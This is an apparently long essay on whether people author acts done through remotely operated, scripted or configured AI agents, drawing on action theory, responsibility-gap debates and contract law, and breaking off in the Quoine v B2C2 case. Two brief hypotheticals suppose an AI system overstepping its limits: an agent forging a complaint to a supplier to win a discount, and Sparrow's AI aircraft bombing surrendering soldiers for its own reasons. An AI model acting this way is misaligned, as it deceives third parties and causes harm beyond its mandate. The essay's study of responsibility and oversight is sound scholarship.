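# Whose act is it? Human authorship when an AI system is remotely operated, scripted or configured

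## Three ways of acting through a machine

A person is the author of an act when it is their own doing, not merely something they answer for. If a child breaks a window with a stone and a parent pays for it, the parent answers for the damage, but the child is the one who broke the window, even if nobody ever makes the child pay. This distinction is mostly easy to draw between people. Machines complicate it because a person can act through a machine in several quite different ways, some of which leave the machine much to decide.

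Engineers have graded these arrangements for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled underwater machines. Later scales cover self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human input. These scales mostly grade how much of the work passes from human to machine. Who decided what the machine would do seems to matter more for authorship, and a coarser division shows that more clearly.

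### Remote operation, scripting and configuring

In remote operation, a human controls the system from a distance, choosing each move as it happens. In scripting, a human writes rules in advance that determine what the system will do in each case the human foresees. In configuring, a human sets a goal, permissions and limits, and the system chooses how to reach the goal.

Take a manager who buys parts for a firm through software, and who could do it in any of the three ways:

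| | Remote operation | Scripting | Configuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the manager does | Clicks each order from home | Writes a script that buys 100 units whenever the price is under $50 | Tells an AI agent to keep the firm stocked and spend at most $10,000 |
| When the manager decides | At the moment of each order | Once, before any order | Once, before any order |
| How specific the decision is | This many units at this price, now | A fixed quantity for every price that may come up | A goal and a ceiling |
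| Discretion left to the software | Practically none | None within the rule | How many units, at what price and when |

One morning the agent orders 180 units at $55, for $9,900. The order breaks no rule, but it surprises the manager, who expected something like the usual hundred units at under $50.

Discretion is the room that the person or machine carrying out a task has to decide what to do, and in this example one can count the options. At $55 the script can only do nothing. The agent can buy any number of units from 1 to 181 and stay under the ceiling, or it can wait for a better price. The manager made both decisions in advance, so timing does not separate the script from the agent. A manager who wrote the script and then went on holiday has still decided more about next Tuesday's order than one who watches the agent's screen.

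Surprise doesn't separate the script from the agent either. Suppose the script checks the price every hour, and the price stays at $49 for eight hours. It will buy 800 units for $39,200, and the manager may be horrified. But the script is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and state, so anyone could have worked out beforehand what it would do at those prices. The rule determined every order, though the manager hadn't thought it through. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law, allows for such surprises. According to its guide, the optional article on unexpected actions covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. The manager could not have derived the agent's figure of 180 units, however carefully they thought, because nothing they had written determined it.

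Existing scales for AI agents cover only part of this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it run without the user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, in which the model, its tools and its computer stay the same and only the design changes. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, and the user can comment, ask for changes or pause the work but may be unable to take over. So people choose the mode. A very capable agent can still run under close remote operation, and a firm that configures one has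 decided to leave it some discretion.

A script is hard to place on such a scale. Because it runs with no user involvement, it would sit near the observer end, next to the freest agents, although it has nothing to decide. Feng and colleagues partly address this problem by separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. Software that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy and low agency. But in their examples agency varies with the range of tools the software can use, and the buying script and the buying agent may well have the same purchasing tool. They differ in discretion, which neither measure isolates.

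Real systems also mix the modes. If the agent had asked permission to order the 180 units and the manager had clicked "approve", a human choice would have come immediately before the order, as in remote operation, but the number would still have come from the agent. Whether such a click makes the order the manager's own presumably depends on what the manager knew and could have changed. The three labels are therefore safer to apply to particular decisions than to whole products.

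### How an AI agent gets from an instruction to an act

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text and produces more of it. Such a model can write a shopping list, but it cannot act on the world by itself (Riedl and Desai 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). Developers therefore add tools, ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format, and run the model and tools in a loop. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in this way and work from the feedback.

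For the parts order, the loop might go like this. The manager's instruction goes in as text, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a request for the stock count, and the software runs the query and appends the answer to the text. The model processes the longer text and writes a request for the current price, and the software adds the result, $55. Perhaps the model then opens the supplier's website and finds a notice of delays next month. It writes an order for 180 units, and the software sends it. The loop ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a stopping condition that the developer set, such as a maximum number of steps.

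The output also varies. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, favouring likelier words, so the same instruction on the same morning might have produced an order for 120 units, or none. Small differences also affect later steps. If the agent never opens the page with the notice about delays, it works from a different text at every step after that. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe such agents' behaviour as stochastic (it depends on chance and on the path so far), dynamic (it changes as the user interacts with the agent) and adaptive (it changes direction when the context changes). They contrast it with rule-bound automation such as the form-filling in tax software.

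Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which programmers fix the path in code and the model fills in particular steps. This distinction is close to, but not identical to, the one between configuring and scripting. Suppose a workflow always checks the price first, then has the model judge whether the supplier's latest email signals a shortage, and buys 200 units if it does and 100 if it doesn't. The manager has scripted the path and both possible quantities, but the judgement about the email is left to the model.

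What an instruction leaves out probably loosens its link to the act more than randomness does. Riedl and Desai call this under-specification, and say both lawyers and computer scientists have to deal with it because nobody can list every acceptable and unacceptable action in a complicated setting. Someone who asks an assistant to send a document by overnight mail usually doesn't name a carrier, so the assistant chooses one based on a reasonable reading of the request. Software can fill such gaps badly. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The manager's instruction has similar gaps. It doesn't specify whether "stocked" means for a week or for a quarter, or whether the $10,000 limit applies per order, per month or in total. The manager very likely knows the answers but didn't give them to the agent.

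The agent fills those gaps partly with what it comes across while it runs, like the notice about delays, and partly with what the model learned in training. Riedl and Desai note that when developers train models to follow instructions, the models also get better at inferring what a request leaves unsaid, and that an agent's objective may come from the developer, the user or both. So the figure of 180 units may result partly from the work of a company that has never heard of the manager.

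The instruction still rules out most of the purchases the agent might otherwise have made. How reliably it does so depends on how the limit is enforced. If the purchasing tool rejects any order over $10,000, the limit is itself a small script and holds whatever the model writes. If the limit is only stated in the instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows them.

Mukherjee and Chang go further, arguing that human and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably attribute particular elements of the result to either. They say the law should then stop trying to separate the contributions and treat them as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility. This is plausible for their main example, a long research report that an agent compiles by choosing and weighing sources, but much less so for the parts order. A decent log would show that the manager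 set the goal and the ceiling and that the agent determined the quantity and timing. The log would not settle whether setting a ceiling makes someone the author of an order that falls beneath it.

### Four questions about one order

"Who is responsible for the 180 units?" runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers.

The first question is who caused the order. The manager did, in the sense that it would not have been placed without the instruction. But the supplier who set the price at $55 and the developer who trained the model also contributed. Causation in this loose sense includes many people. It also doesn't distinguish the three modes, because each involves a human act (the click, the script or the instruction) without which the parts would not have arrived.

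Whose act it was is a narrower question. When the manager clicks, there is little doubt that the purchase is the manager's act. The case is nearly as strong with the script, because the manager's rule fixed the exact size of the order. Reasonable people can disagree about the agent's purchase, since the manager clearly chose to restock the firm but did not choose to buy 180 parts at $55 each. Perhaps restocking the firm was the manager's act and this particular purchase was not. It is then unclear whose act the purchase was, and some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap" here, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

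Attribution is a legal rule that treats an act as a given person's, whether or not that person chose it. UNCITRAL deliberately separates attribution from the person's state of mind, so under its model law the manager's surprise would not be enough to prevent it. Such a rule can assign an act to someone even when there is no definite answer to who authored it.

Liability is the duty to bear the legal consequences. The UNCITRAL guide describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step towards liability, and leaves the allocation of liability to other law. Attribution and liability both differ from authorship. The manager buys on behalf of the firm, so the firm is the manager's principal and normally owes the money, even when the manager personally clicks every order. That is the clearest case of the manager being the author, yet the firm pays. The firm's duty to pay for the agent's 180 units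 is therefore little evidence of whose act the purchase was.

Copyright authorship concerns who created the expression in a text or picture, not who performed an act, but a similar distinction applies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. It also concluded that the issue is the degree of human control rather than the predictability of the outcome.

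### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument addresses authorship most directly. It can show that a test of authorship is bad, as the example of the runaway script does for the idea that people are authors only of what they expected. However, the manager can't use it to find out who will have to pay the supplier.

Courts and legislators have long experience with people who act through employees, brokers and machines, and the rules of private law often determine clearly who is bound. But many of those rules exist to protect a supplier who has already shipped the parts or a bystander who got hurt, and a rule that makes the firm bear a loss may reflect only that somebody had to bear it. Criminal law is somewhat more informative about authorship, because guilt for serious offences usually depends on what the accused knew or intended. Rules on signatures and votes may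 be more informative still, because they sometimes require that an act be the person's own, and officials have had to decide what outside help is compatible with that. But a signature or a ballot is a single formal act with few options, so it is a poor model for months of purchasing.

Military and traffic authorities have had to write rules for machines that move while the human is elsewhere. They had to define "operator" and "driver" in ways that worked in practice. But these definitions also serve purposes such as safety and a clear chain of command, so a rule that names someone the driver may mean only that this person needs the licence.

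Experiments measure how people behave when they act through a machine, and whom they and others blame afterwards. They can show whether people who hand a task to software behave worse than people who do it themselves, but not whether those who feel less responsible are right to feel that way, since a person can feel detached from something they clearly did.

Records from deployed agents show how often users step in and what happens when they don't. These records are the best evidence of whether human oversight takes place at all, though they are weaker evidence of whether it is meaningful. A log may show that the manager clicked "approve" four seconds after the request for 180 units appeared, but not whether the manager read the number.

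## Philosophical arguments about whose act it is

### How far one act reaches

The manager physically did nothing more than press some keys to order the 180 units. One explanation in the philosophy of action for how this can amount to buying parts is that pressing the keys and making the purchase are one act under two descriptions. Donald Davidson defended this view in "Agency" (1971), using the example of someone who comes home and flips a switch. By flipping it, they turn on the light, illuminate the room and alert a prowler they don't know is there. Davidson counted this as one act with four descriptions. George quotes his conclusion in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

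Joel Feinberg had already named this pattern the accordion effect. A speaker can stretch the description of an act to include its results, or shrink it to the movement of a finger. Davidson limited this by holding that something is a person's act only if they did it intentionally under at least one description. Someone who empties a cup of coffee into the sink, thinking it is tea, has poured away the coffee, because they meant to empty the cup. If someone else jogs their elbow and the coffee spills, the spill is not their act.

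By this test, the manager buys the parts in all three cases. The manager who clicks an order for 180 units buys them intentionally. The manager whose script buys 800 units at $49 doesn't buy them intentionally under that description, but still buys them, because running the script was intentional. The manager who tells an agent to keep the firm stocked, and finds the next morning that it has ordered 180 units at $55, buys those units too. That manager didn't know the figure beforehand, but the person who flipped the switch alerted the prowler without knowing he was there.

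This argument seems too easy, because the accordion effect doesn't normally extend through other people. If the manager talks a colleague into buying 180 units from her own budget, we would say that the manager got her to buy them, not that the manager bought them, even if the manager's words led to the purchase as reliably as any keystroke. So before anyone can extend the manager's act to include the agent's order, they have to decide whether the agent is more like a light switch or more like the colleague, and redescribing the act doesn't help them decide.

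Some philosophers also deny that there is a single act to stretch. *Agents and Their Actions* holds that actions aren't events at all, and that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two are typically different actions. Sending the instruction would then be one action and buying the parts another. The manager would still have done both, so this dispute matters less for authorship than it may seem. Both sides rely on the word "by", and both still need to explain why the manager wouldn't count as buying the parts by instructing a colleague to buy them.

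Scripts also make it harder to say when an act happens. In "The Time of a Killing" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the one-act view with cases of delayed death. Suppose A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk. If the killing is the shooting, A has killed B while B is still alive. If the killing is a longer event that includes the death, A may still be killing B while A is asleep, or even after A has died. The delay can last decades. John Hinckley shot James Brady in 1981, Brady died of the wound in 2014, and the authorities ruled the death a homicide.

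Bennett, in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, agrees with Thomson that if A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk, no short answer to when A killed B is fully satisfactory. "At dawn" suggests that B died at dawn, and "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk. But he denies that the delay makes the idea of when a killing happens hazy, and for most purposes one can give the times of both the shooting and the death.

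The same goes for a script. A manager might write one on Monday and go on holiday, and the order goes out on Friday, when the price drops below $50. Whether the purchase is dated to Monday or Friday, nobody else did anything on Friday that could make it theirs, just as nobody else did anything in the 33 years before Brady died that could make Hinckley's act theirs. The same puzzle about timing arises for an agent configured on Monday.

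Time matters in another way, because someone has to decide how far back to look. *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime* (Katz, 2022) discusses two criminal cases that the legal scholar Mark Kelman emphasized. In *Decina*, a driver had an epileptic seizure and ran someone over, and the court looked back to when he voluntarily got into the car. In *Martin*, the defendant was drunk in public only because the police had taken him there, and the court accepted that he hadn't gone voluntarily. Kelman calls the first approach "broad time-framing" and thinks the courts were capricious.

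There is at least a good reason to use the broad frame for a script, because the manager's decision on Monday fixed the size of Friday's order. In the agent case, the manager also acted voluntarily on Monday but did not decide how many units to buy.

### When someone else's choice intervenes

The classic account of why the colleague makes a difference is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the fire and it spreads, that person has burned down the forest. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned down the forest, even though there would have been no flames without the cigarette. For Hart and Honoré, a later human act breaks the causal chain when it is free, deliberate and informed. A stranger who acted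 under threat, or who thought the petrol was water, wouldn't break it.

In remote operation, nothing comes between the manager's choice and the order. With the script, a fall in price does, but like a breeze that spreads a fire, it doesn't break the causal link between the two. The agent is harder to classify. It set the order at 180 units rather than 120 because of a notice about delays, which looks informed and perhaps even deliberate. Whether it was free in the relevant sense depends on a question about machines that philosophers haven't settled.

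The manager also invited the choice, whereas the smoker didn't invite the stranger. Suppose someone hires a killer and leaves the method to him. The hirer shares the blame for the murder, but the shot is still the killer's act. Inviting a choice therefore preserves responsibility but not authorship, which may not be the result the supplier would hope for. If the agent really were a free chooser, the manager would be in something like the hirer's position.

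Hart and Honoré's scheme allows the causal chain to be cut even when nobody else can own the deed. Freakish coincidences cut it, as free acts do: if A knocks B down and a tree happens to fall on B where he lies, A didn't kill B, and neither did anyone else. This answers the objection that the rule about free acts makes sense only between people, because a free act hands the deed to somebody who can own it, whereas cutting the chain at a software agent would leave the order with nobody. An agent's order could cut the chain as the tree does, without being a choice, if it were strange enough. An order for 180 parts at a slightly high price isn't, though selling the firm's forklift to pay for them would be a closer comparison.

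### Deeds that count as someone else's

People also act through others in cases where the chain of causes hardly matters. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) uses the title term for cases in which what one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as another's having done something. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy. When the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. Ludwig (2014) had earlier analyzed how a group announces something through a spokesperson, and argued that rules make the spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement. The lawyers may have chosen the wording and the day of the filing quite freely, but it is still the corporation's filing because a rule makes it so.

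A manager who places the order by clicking or by running a script doesn't need a proxy, but the configured agent fits the lawyers' role rather well. If the firm and its suppliers treat orders from the firm's purchasing account as the firm's own, the firm has bought 180 parts, regardless of whether a person or the agent chose that number.

*Proxy Responsibility (2026)* treats proxy actions as intentional acts to which both principal and proxy contribute. Its everyday examples include a landlord who sells through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. The estate agent intends to sell the house, but the software purchasing agent may not intend anything, and if it doesn't, it can't be a proxy in this full sense.

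For purchases this probably matters less than it seems. A vending machine has no intentions, yet its owner sells a drink each time a can drops. Buying, selling, filing and announcing are acts created by rules, and a person performs them by doing whatever the rules count as performing them. Eating lunch is not such an act, and nobody can do it by proxy. Similarly, if a firm's delivery robot runs over someone's foot, a rule may make the firm pay, but no rule can make the accident something the manager did with their own hands. Even for purchases, the test comes close to bare attribution, because it can establish that the firm bought the parts but not whether anyone at the firm chose to buy 180.

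### The responsibility gap

If the agent's choice breaks the chain and no rule assigns the result to anyone, there may be nobody left to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made this argument in 2004 about machines that learn. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
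2. With ordinary machines, somebody usually has that control. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

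Matthias adds that society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to face the gap. The manual in step 2 can be unwritten common knowledge. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Matthias's examples cover all three modes. In the first, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible, so remote operation doesn't guarantee control. At the other extreme, a programmer who writes out the machine's behaviour line by line can inspect and correct every statement, and every error is the programmer's own.

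Matthias then changes the example so that the Mars vehicle stores video images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole again, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the decision rested on what the vehicle recorded after it landed. Matthias makes the same point about an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow them.

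This only partly fits the manager's agent. If the model behind it keeps the same parameters from one order to the next, it isn't learning in Matthias's sense. It is unpredictable for other reasons, such as chance and the gaps in its instruction, but one could rewrite step 3 to cover those.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. People can often predict how a machine will behave overall without being able to predict a particular case. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of elevators run close to their best, that is no guarantee against error and so doesn't help with responsibility. But a guarantee is a lot to ask for. An accountant who bets the firm's money on roulette can't predict the number either, and nobody concludes that the accountant isn't responsible.

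In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gives an argument that doesn't depend on unpredictability alone. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

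Sparrow rules out the programmers first. They may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. And if the system learns from experience, it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so its autonomy breaks the connection between them and what it does. He compares them to the parents of children who have left home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, but Sparrow argues that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses its own targets. Whoever fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and armies tend to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But people want smart weapons because they should be more reliable than shells, and they differ from shells in choosing their own targets. The officer's orders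 influence that choice but don't determine it.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To punish it, people would have to be able to make it suffer in a way that could move them to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If they could, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of humans would still put persons at risk. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

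Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers explains his position best. Child soldiers decide enough for themselves that their commanders don't control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible. When they kill civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. This is hard to accept, because the officer who armed them seems about as blameworthy as anyone could be. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for using children as soldiers but didn't decide on each killing. In that case he has described a gap in authorship, but it is much less clear that there is also a gap in responsibility.

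His argument also needs a strong kind of autonomy. He takes fully autonomous agents to act on ends that they have, in some sense, chosen themselves. The purchasing agent could decide how to restock the firm but not whether to, so it probably falls at the lower edge of Sparrow's troublesome region, if it falls there at all.

Having a human approve each decision wouldn't completely solve the problem. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on the icon. A manager who approves 180 units because the agent reports a shortage is in the same position if the report is wrong.

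### Attempts to close the gap

Several philosophers have replied that commanders do have control. On one version, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if the commander gave the order and not otherwise. The order needn't mention the outcome. The commander only needs a real alternative, such as leaving the weapon in its hangar.

This works well for some descriptions of the manager's order and badly for others. The manager controlled whether the agent would be spending up to $10,000 on parts, but not the figure of 180, because the same instruction could have led to a different quantity. For blame, the broader description is often enough. For example, someone who sets a device to shoot one of two people at random is responsible for the death of whichever one it hits.

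However, control of this kind isn't authorship. A general may have it over well-trained troops, but the shots the soldiers fire are still their own acts. A commander could also have control over a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and defenders of the reply grant that responsibility may need a separate condition about knowledge.

Other philosophers reply that machines don't act independently in the way the gap requires. A self-driving car has goals and follows traffic rules, but the passenger chooses the destination, lawmakers and engineers choose the rules, and somebody can step in. The car can't defend its driving or change its principles when someone criticises them. These philosophers describe the driving as a collaboration under human authority. They imagine an adult robbing a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult supervises, would give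 orders if necessary, and is obviously the one to blame.

To find the right human, one can then ask who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands at least roughly how it works. For a privately owned self-driving car, the answers may be different people, since the traveller sets the goal and the company that updates the software determines the means. In the parts order, likewise, the manager set the goal and the developer had a hand in how the agent pursued it.

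Critics have objected that collaboration requires capacities that current AI systems lack, and that people use these systems as instruments. That would, if anything, make the manager's position clearer, because people don't share authorship with their tools. The reply's reliance on supervision is more awkward, because the adult in the bank is watching the child, whereas nobody was watching the agent when the order for 180 units went out.

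Kropp and Renner take the idea of shared agency further in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, a study of machine learning in healthcare. They argue that agency emerges from the interactions of medical staff, patients, organisations and devices. A robot can't act without people to deploy and maintain it, and those people have nothing to deploy or maintain without the robot. That is true, but people and a kettle depend on each other in the same way. If agency belongs to the whole network, naming any one person as the author becomes harder. For the parts order, this view is as unconvincing as Mukherjee and Chang's claim about entangled contributions.

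Some writers don't think there is a gap to close. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that moral responsibility is a flexible practice, and that people can extend it to new technologies as they have before. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not produce a gap, and that a gap, if there is one, need not be a problem. This seems right for the parts order, because a firm can absorb a somewhat expensive purchase that nobody quite decided on. It's less comforting in Sparrow's case, where families want to know who killed the soldiers and why.

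Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The families of those killed would then have someone to hold to account, but the volunteer wouldn't have done the killing, so the proposal doesn't settle whose act it was.

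### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control over a machine would keep people responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from diplomatic and legal debates about weapons, where people used it without a detailed theory of what it meant. In the paper, it means control under which a system's actions reflect human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system.

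They build on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it could respond to reasons, and if the process was their own. Usually it is a process in somebody's head, but it doesn't have to be. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly made it part of how they decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems as part of the process too, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

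- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Had the reasons or the facts been different, it would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it.

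Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the act in space or time. A person at the controls may fail to meet them, for instance if they push a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

Their example of an image classifier shows what tracking demands. The classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The buying script has the same defect. It kept ordering at $49 because it tracked the price, but the manager cared about whether the firm needed parts. By the eighth order the manager had good reasons to stop, and the script couldn't respond to them.

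The agent may track the manager's reasons better than the script does. If it ordered 180 units because of the notice about delays, and would have ordered fewer without it, then it responded to something the manager would have counted as a reason. An agent that surprised the manager can therefore meet the tracking condition better than a script that did exactly what the manager wrote. Anyone who thinks authorship comes from fixing the details will find this backwards, but it isn't absurd, because people sometimes recognise their own purposes in what an assistant did without asking and fail to recognise them in the mechanical result of their own rule.

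The tracking condition doesn't specify which humans' reasons a system must respond to. They can be the reasons of designers or lawmakers, so a car that won't speed for an impatient owner may be under meaningful human control but not under the owner's control. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war in a particular attack and uses it for that attack. The weapon's behavior matches the commander's reasons, and both conditions for meaningful human control are met.

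Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the machine. Together they have all the understanding that the condition requires, but no one person has all of it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap. The same can easily happen in an office where the developer knows how the model tends to fill in vague instructions and the manager knows who will have to explain the invoice, but neither knows both.

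Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions can both be met without making the manager the author of an act. The trusted colleague may respond perfectly to the manager's reasons, and the manager may understand her habits and accept the blame for what she does, but her purchases are still her own acts. The example doesn't refute the conditions, because they are offered as necessary conditions for control. But it means that they come close to showing that a person is the author only when there is no other author between that person and the act, so the argument again depends on whether the AI agent is an author.

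Tracing also has problems. The idea predates its use for machines. In the classic example, described by Shabo, someone is to blame for an impaired decision to drive because it was a foreseeable consequence of an unimpaired decision to drink. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, points out that in many cases that seem to call for tracing, the outcome wasn't foreseeable. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays people off in a rude and insensitive way. Jeff does this without thinking, because at 15 he deliberately made himself a jerk to impress girls. People want to blame Jeff for how he treats the employees, but at 15 he couldn't have foreseen that he would lay anyone off. Vargas sees three possible responses: give up on tracing, revise what responsibility requires people to know, or admit that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

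Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether the outcome was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. As a boy, Jeff couldn't have foreseen that he would lay off those employees on that day in that manner, or perhaps that he would lay off anybody. But tracing requires only that he could have foreseen treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk, and he could have. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit either. Vargas had suggested a version in which Jeff thinks he is only becoming cool, but Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected his new traits to lead him to treat people poorly. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that tracing is much less problematic once we look more closely at what responsibility requires people to know.

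The coarse description works for the parts order, because the manager could easily have foreseen that an agent with a vague goal and a $10,000 ceiling would at some point buy a quantity the manager wouldn't have picked. But a description can be too coarse. Suppose the agent had sent the supplier a forged complaint to get a discount. The manager could have foreseen this only as "the agent does something wrong", which anyone who switches on any machine can foresee. Fischer and Tognazzini's answer seems to work when the foreseeable kind of outcome already includes what was bad about the actual one, as "treats people poorly" does but "something goes wrong" doesn't.

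Matt King and Andrew Khoury hold that responsibility doesn't need tracing, a view Flummer (2016) argues against in *In Defense of Tracing*. King thinks recklessness or negligence fully explains the cases. The drunk driver was reckless in drinking before a drive, and there is no need to carry responsibility forward to the crash. If King is right, any fault of the manager's lies in writing a careless instruction. The manager could be entirely to blame for that without being the author of the order for 180 units.

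### Where the tests disagree

The tests mostly agree about remote operation. The main exceptions are cases where the operator can't see what they are doing or clicks by reflex. The tests disagree about the agent and also about the script, where those based on a human decision behind the details give the opposite answer to the one based on human reasons. In the table, the remote operator clicks an order for 180 units, the script buys 800 units at $49 in one day, and the agent buys 180 units at $55.

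| Test of whether the order is the manager's | Remote operation | Scripting | Configuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redescription: did the manager do it by doing something intentional? | Yes | Yes, without intending 800 units | Yes, unless the agent is more like a colleague than a switch |
| Timing: does a delay take the act away from the manager? | No delay | No | No |
| Intervening choice: does a free choice or a freak event cut the chain? | No | No, a price change is like a breeze | Only if the agent chooses freely or does something bizarre |
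| Proxy agency: does a rule count the order as the firm's? | The manager buys for the firm | The same, by means of the script | Yes, where buyers and sellers accept such a rule |
| Prediction: could someone have known what the system would do? | Yes, unless delay or poor visibility gets in the way | Yes | Not the exact order |
| Command: would the result follow from the order to act, and not otherwise? | Yes | Yes | Yes for some purchase under the ceiling, no for 180 units |
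| Tracking: did the system respond to the manager's reasons? | Yes, if the manager was paying attention | No, it responded only to the price | Yes, if the notice about delays explains the quantity |
| Tracing: did one person understand both the system and their own role? | Usually | Yes, if the manager had thought the rule through | Only if the manager knew how the agent fills gaps |

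## Contract law: when a program's act binds its user

A supplier who has shipped 180 parts mainly wants to know whether the firm has to pay for them. Courts answered this question for simple machines long before AI agents existed. In the 1971 English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that customers accept by putting their money in. The owner doesn't have to know that the customer exists. The question is harder when a program makes a contract that no human would have made.

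### Quoine v B2C2

That happened in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, meaning that it constantly placed orders so that other users always had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program based these orders on prices at other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software took the 20 best orders on the exchange and ran them through a chain of strategies to produce a price. Boonen foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders for the software to work, so he gave it a fallback, or "deep price". For sales of ether, he first set this at a very high number of bitcoin per ether, then at 50, and finally at 10.

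On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The Quoter could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders, and the alert that would have reported the fault was off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. As Quoine had programmed it, the software bought ether for them at the best price available, without contacting them first. Soon the best price available was B2C2's offer of 10 bitcoin.

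The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that rate. In 13 trades (the dissenting judge counts seven), B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin.

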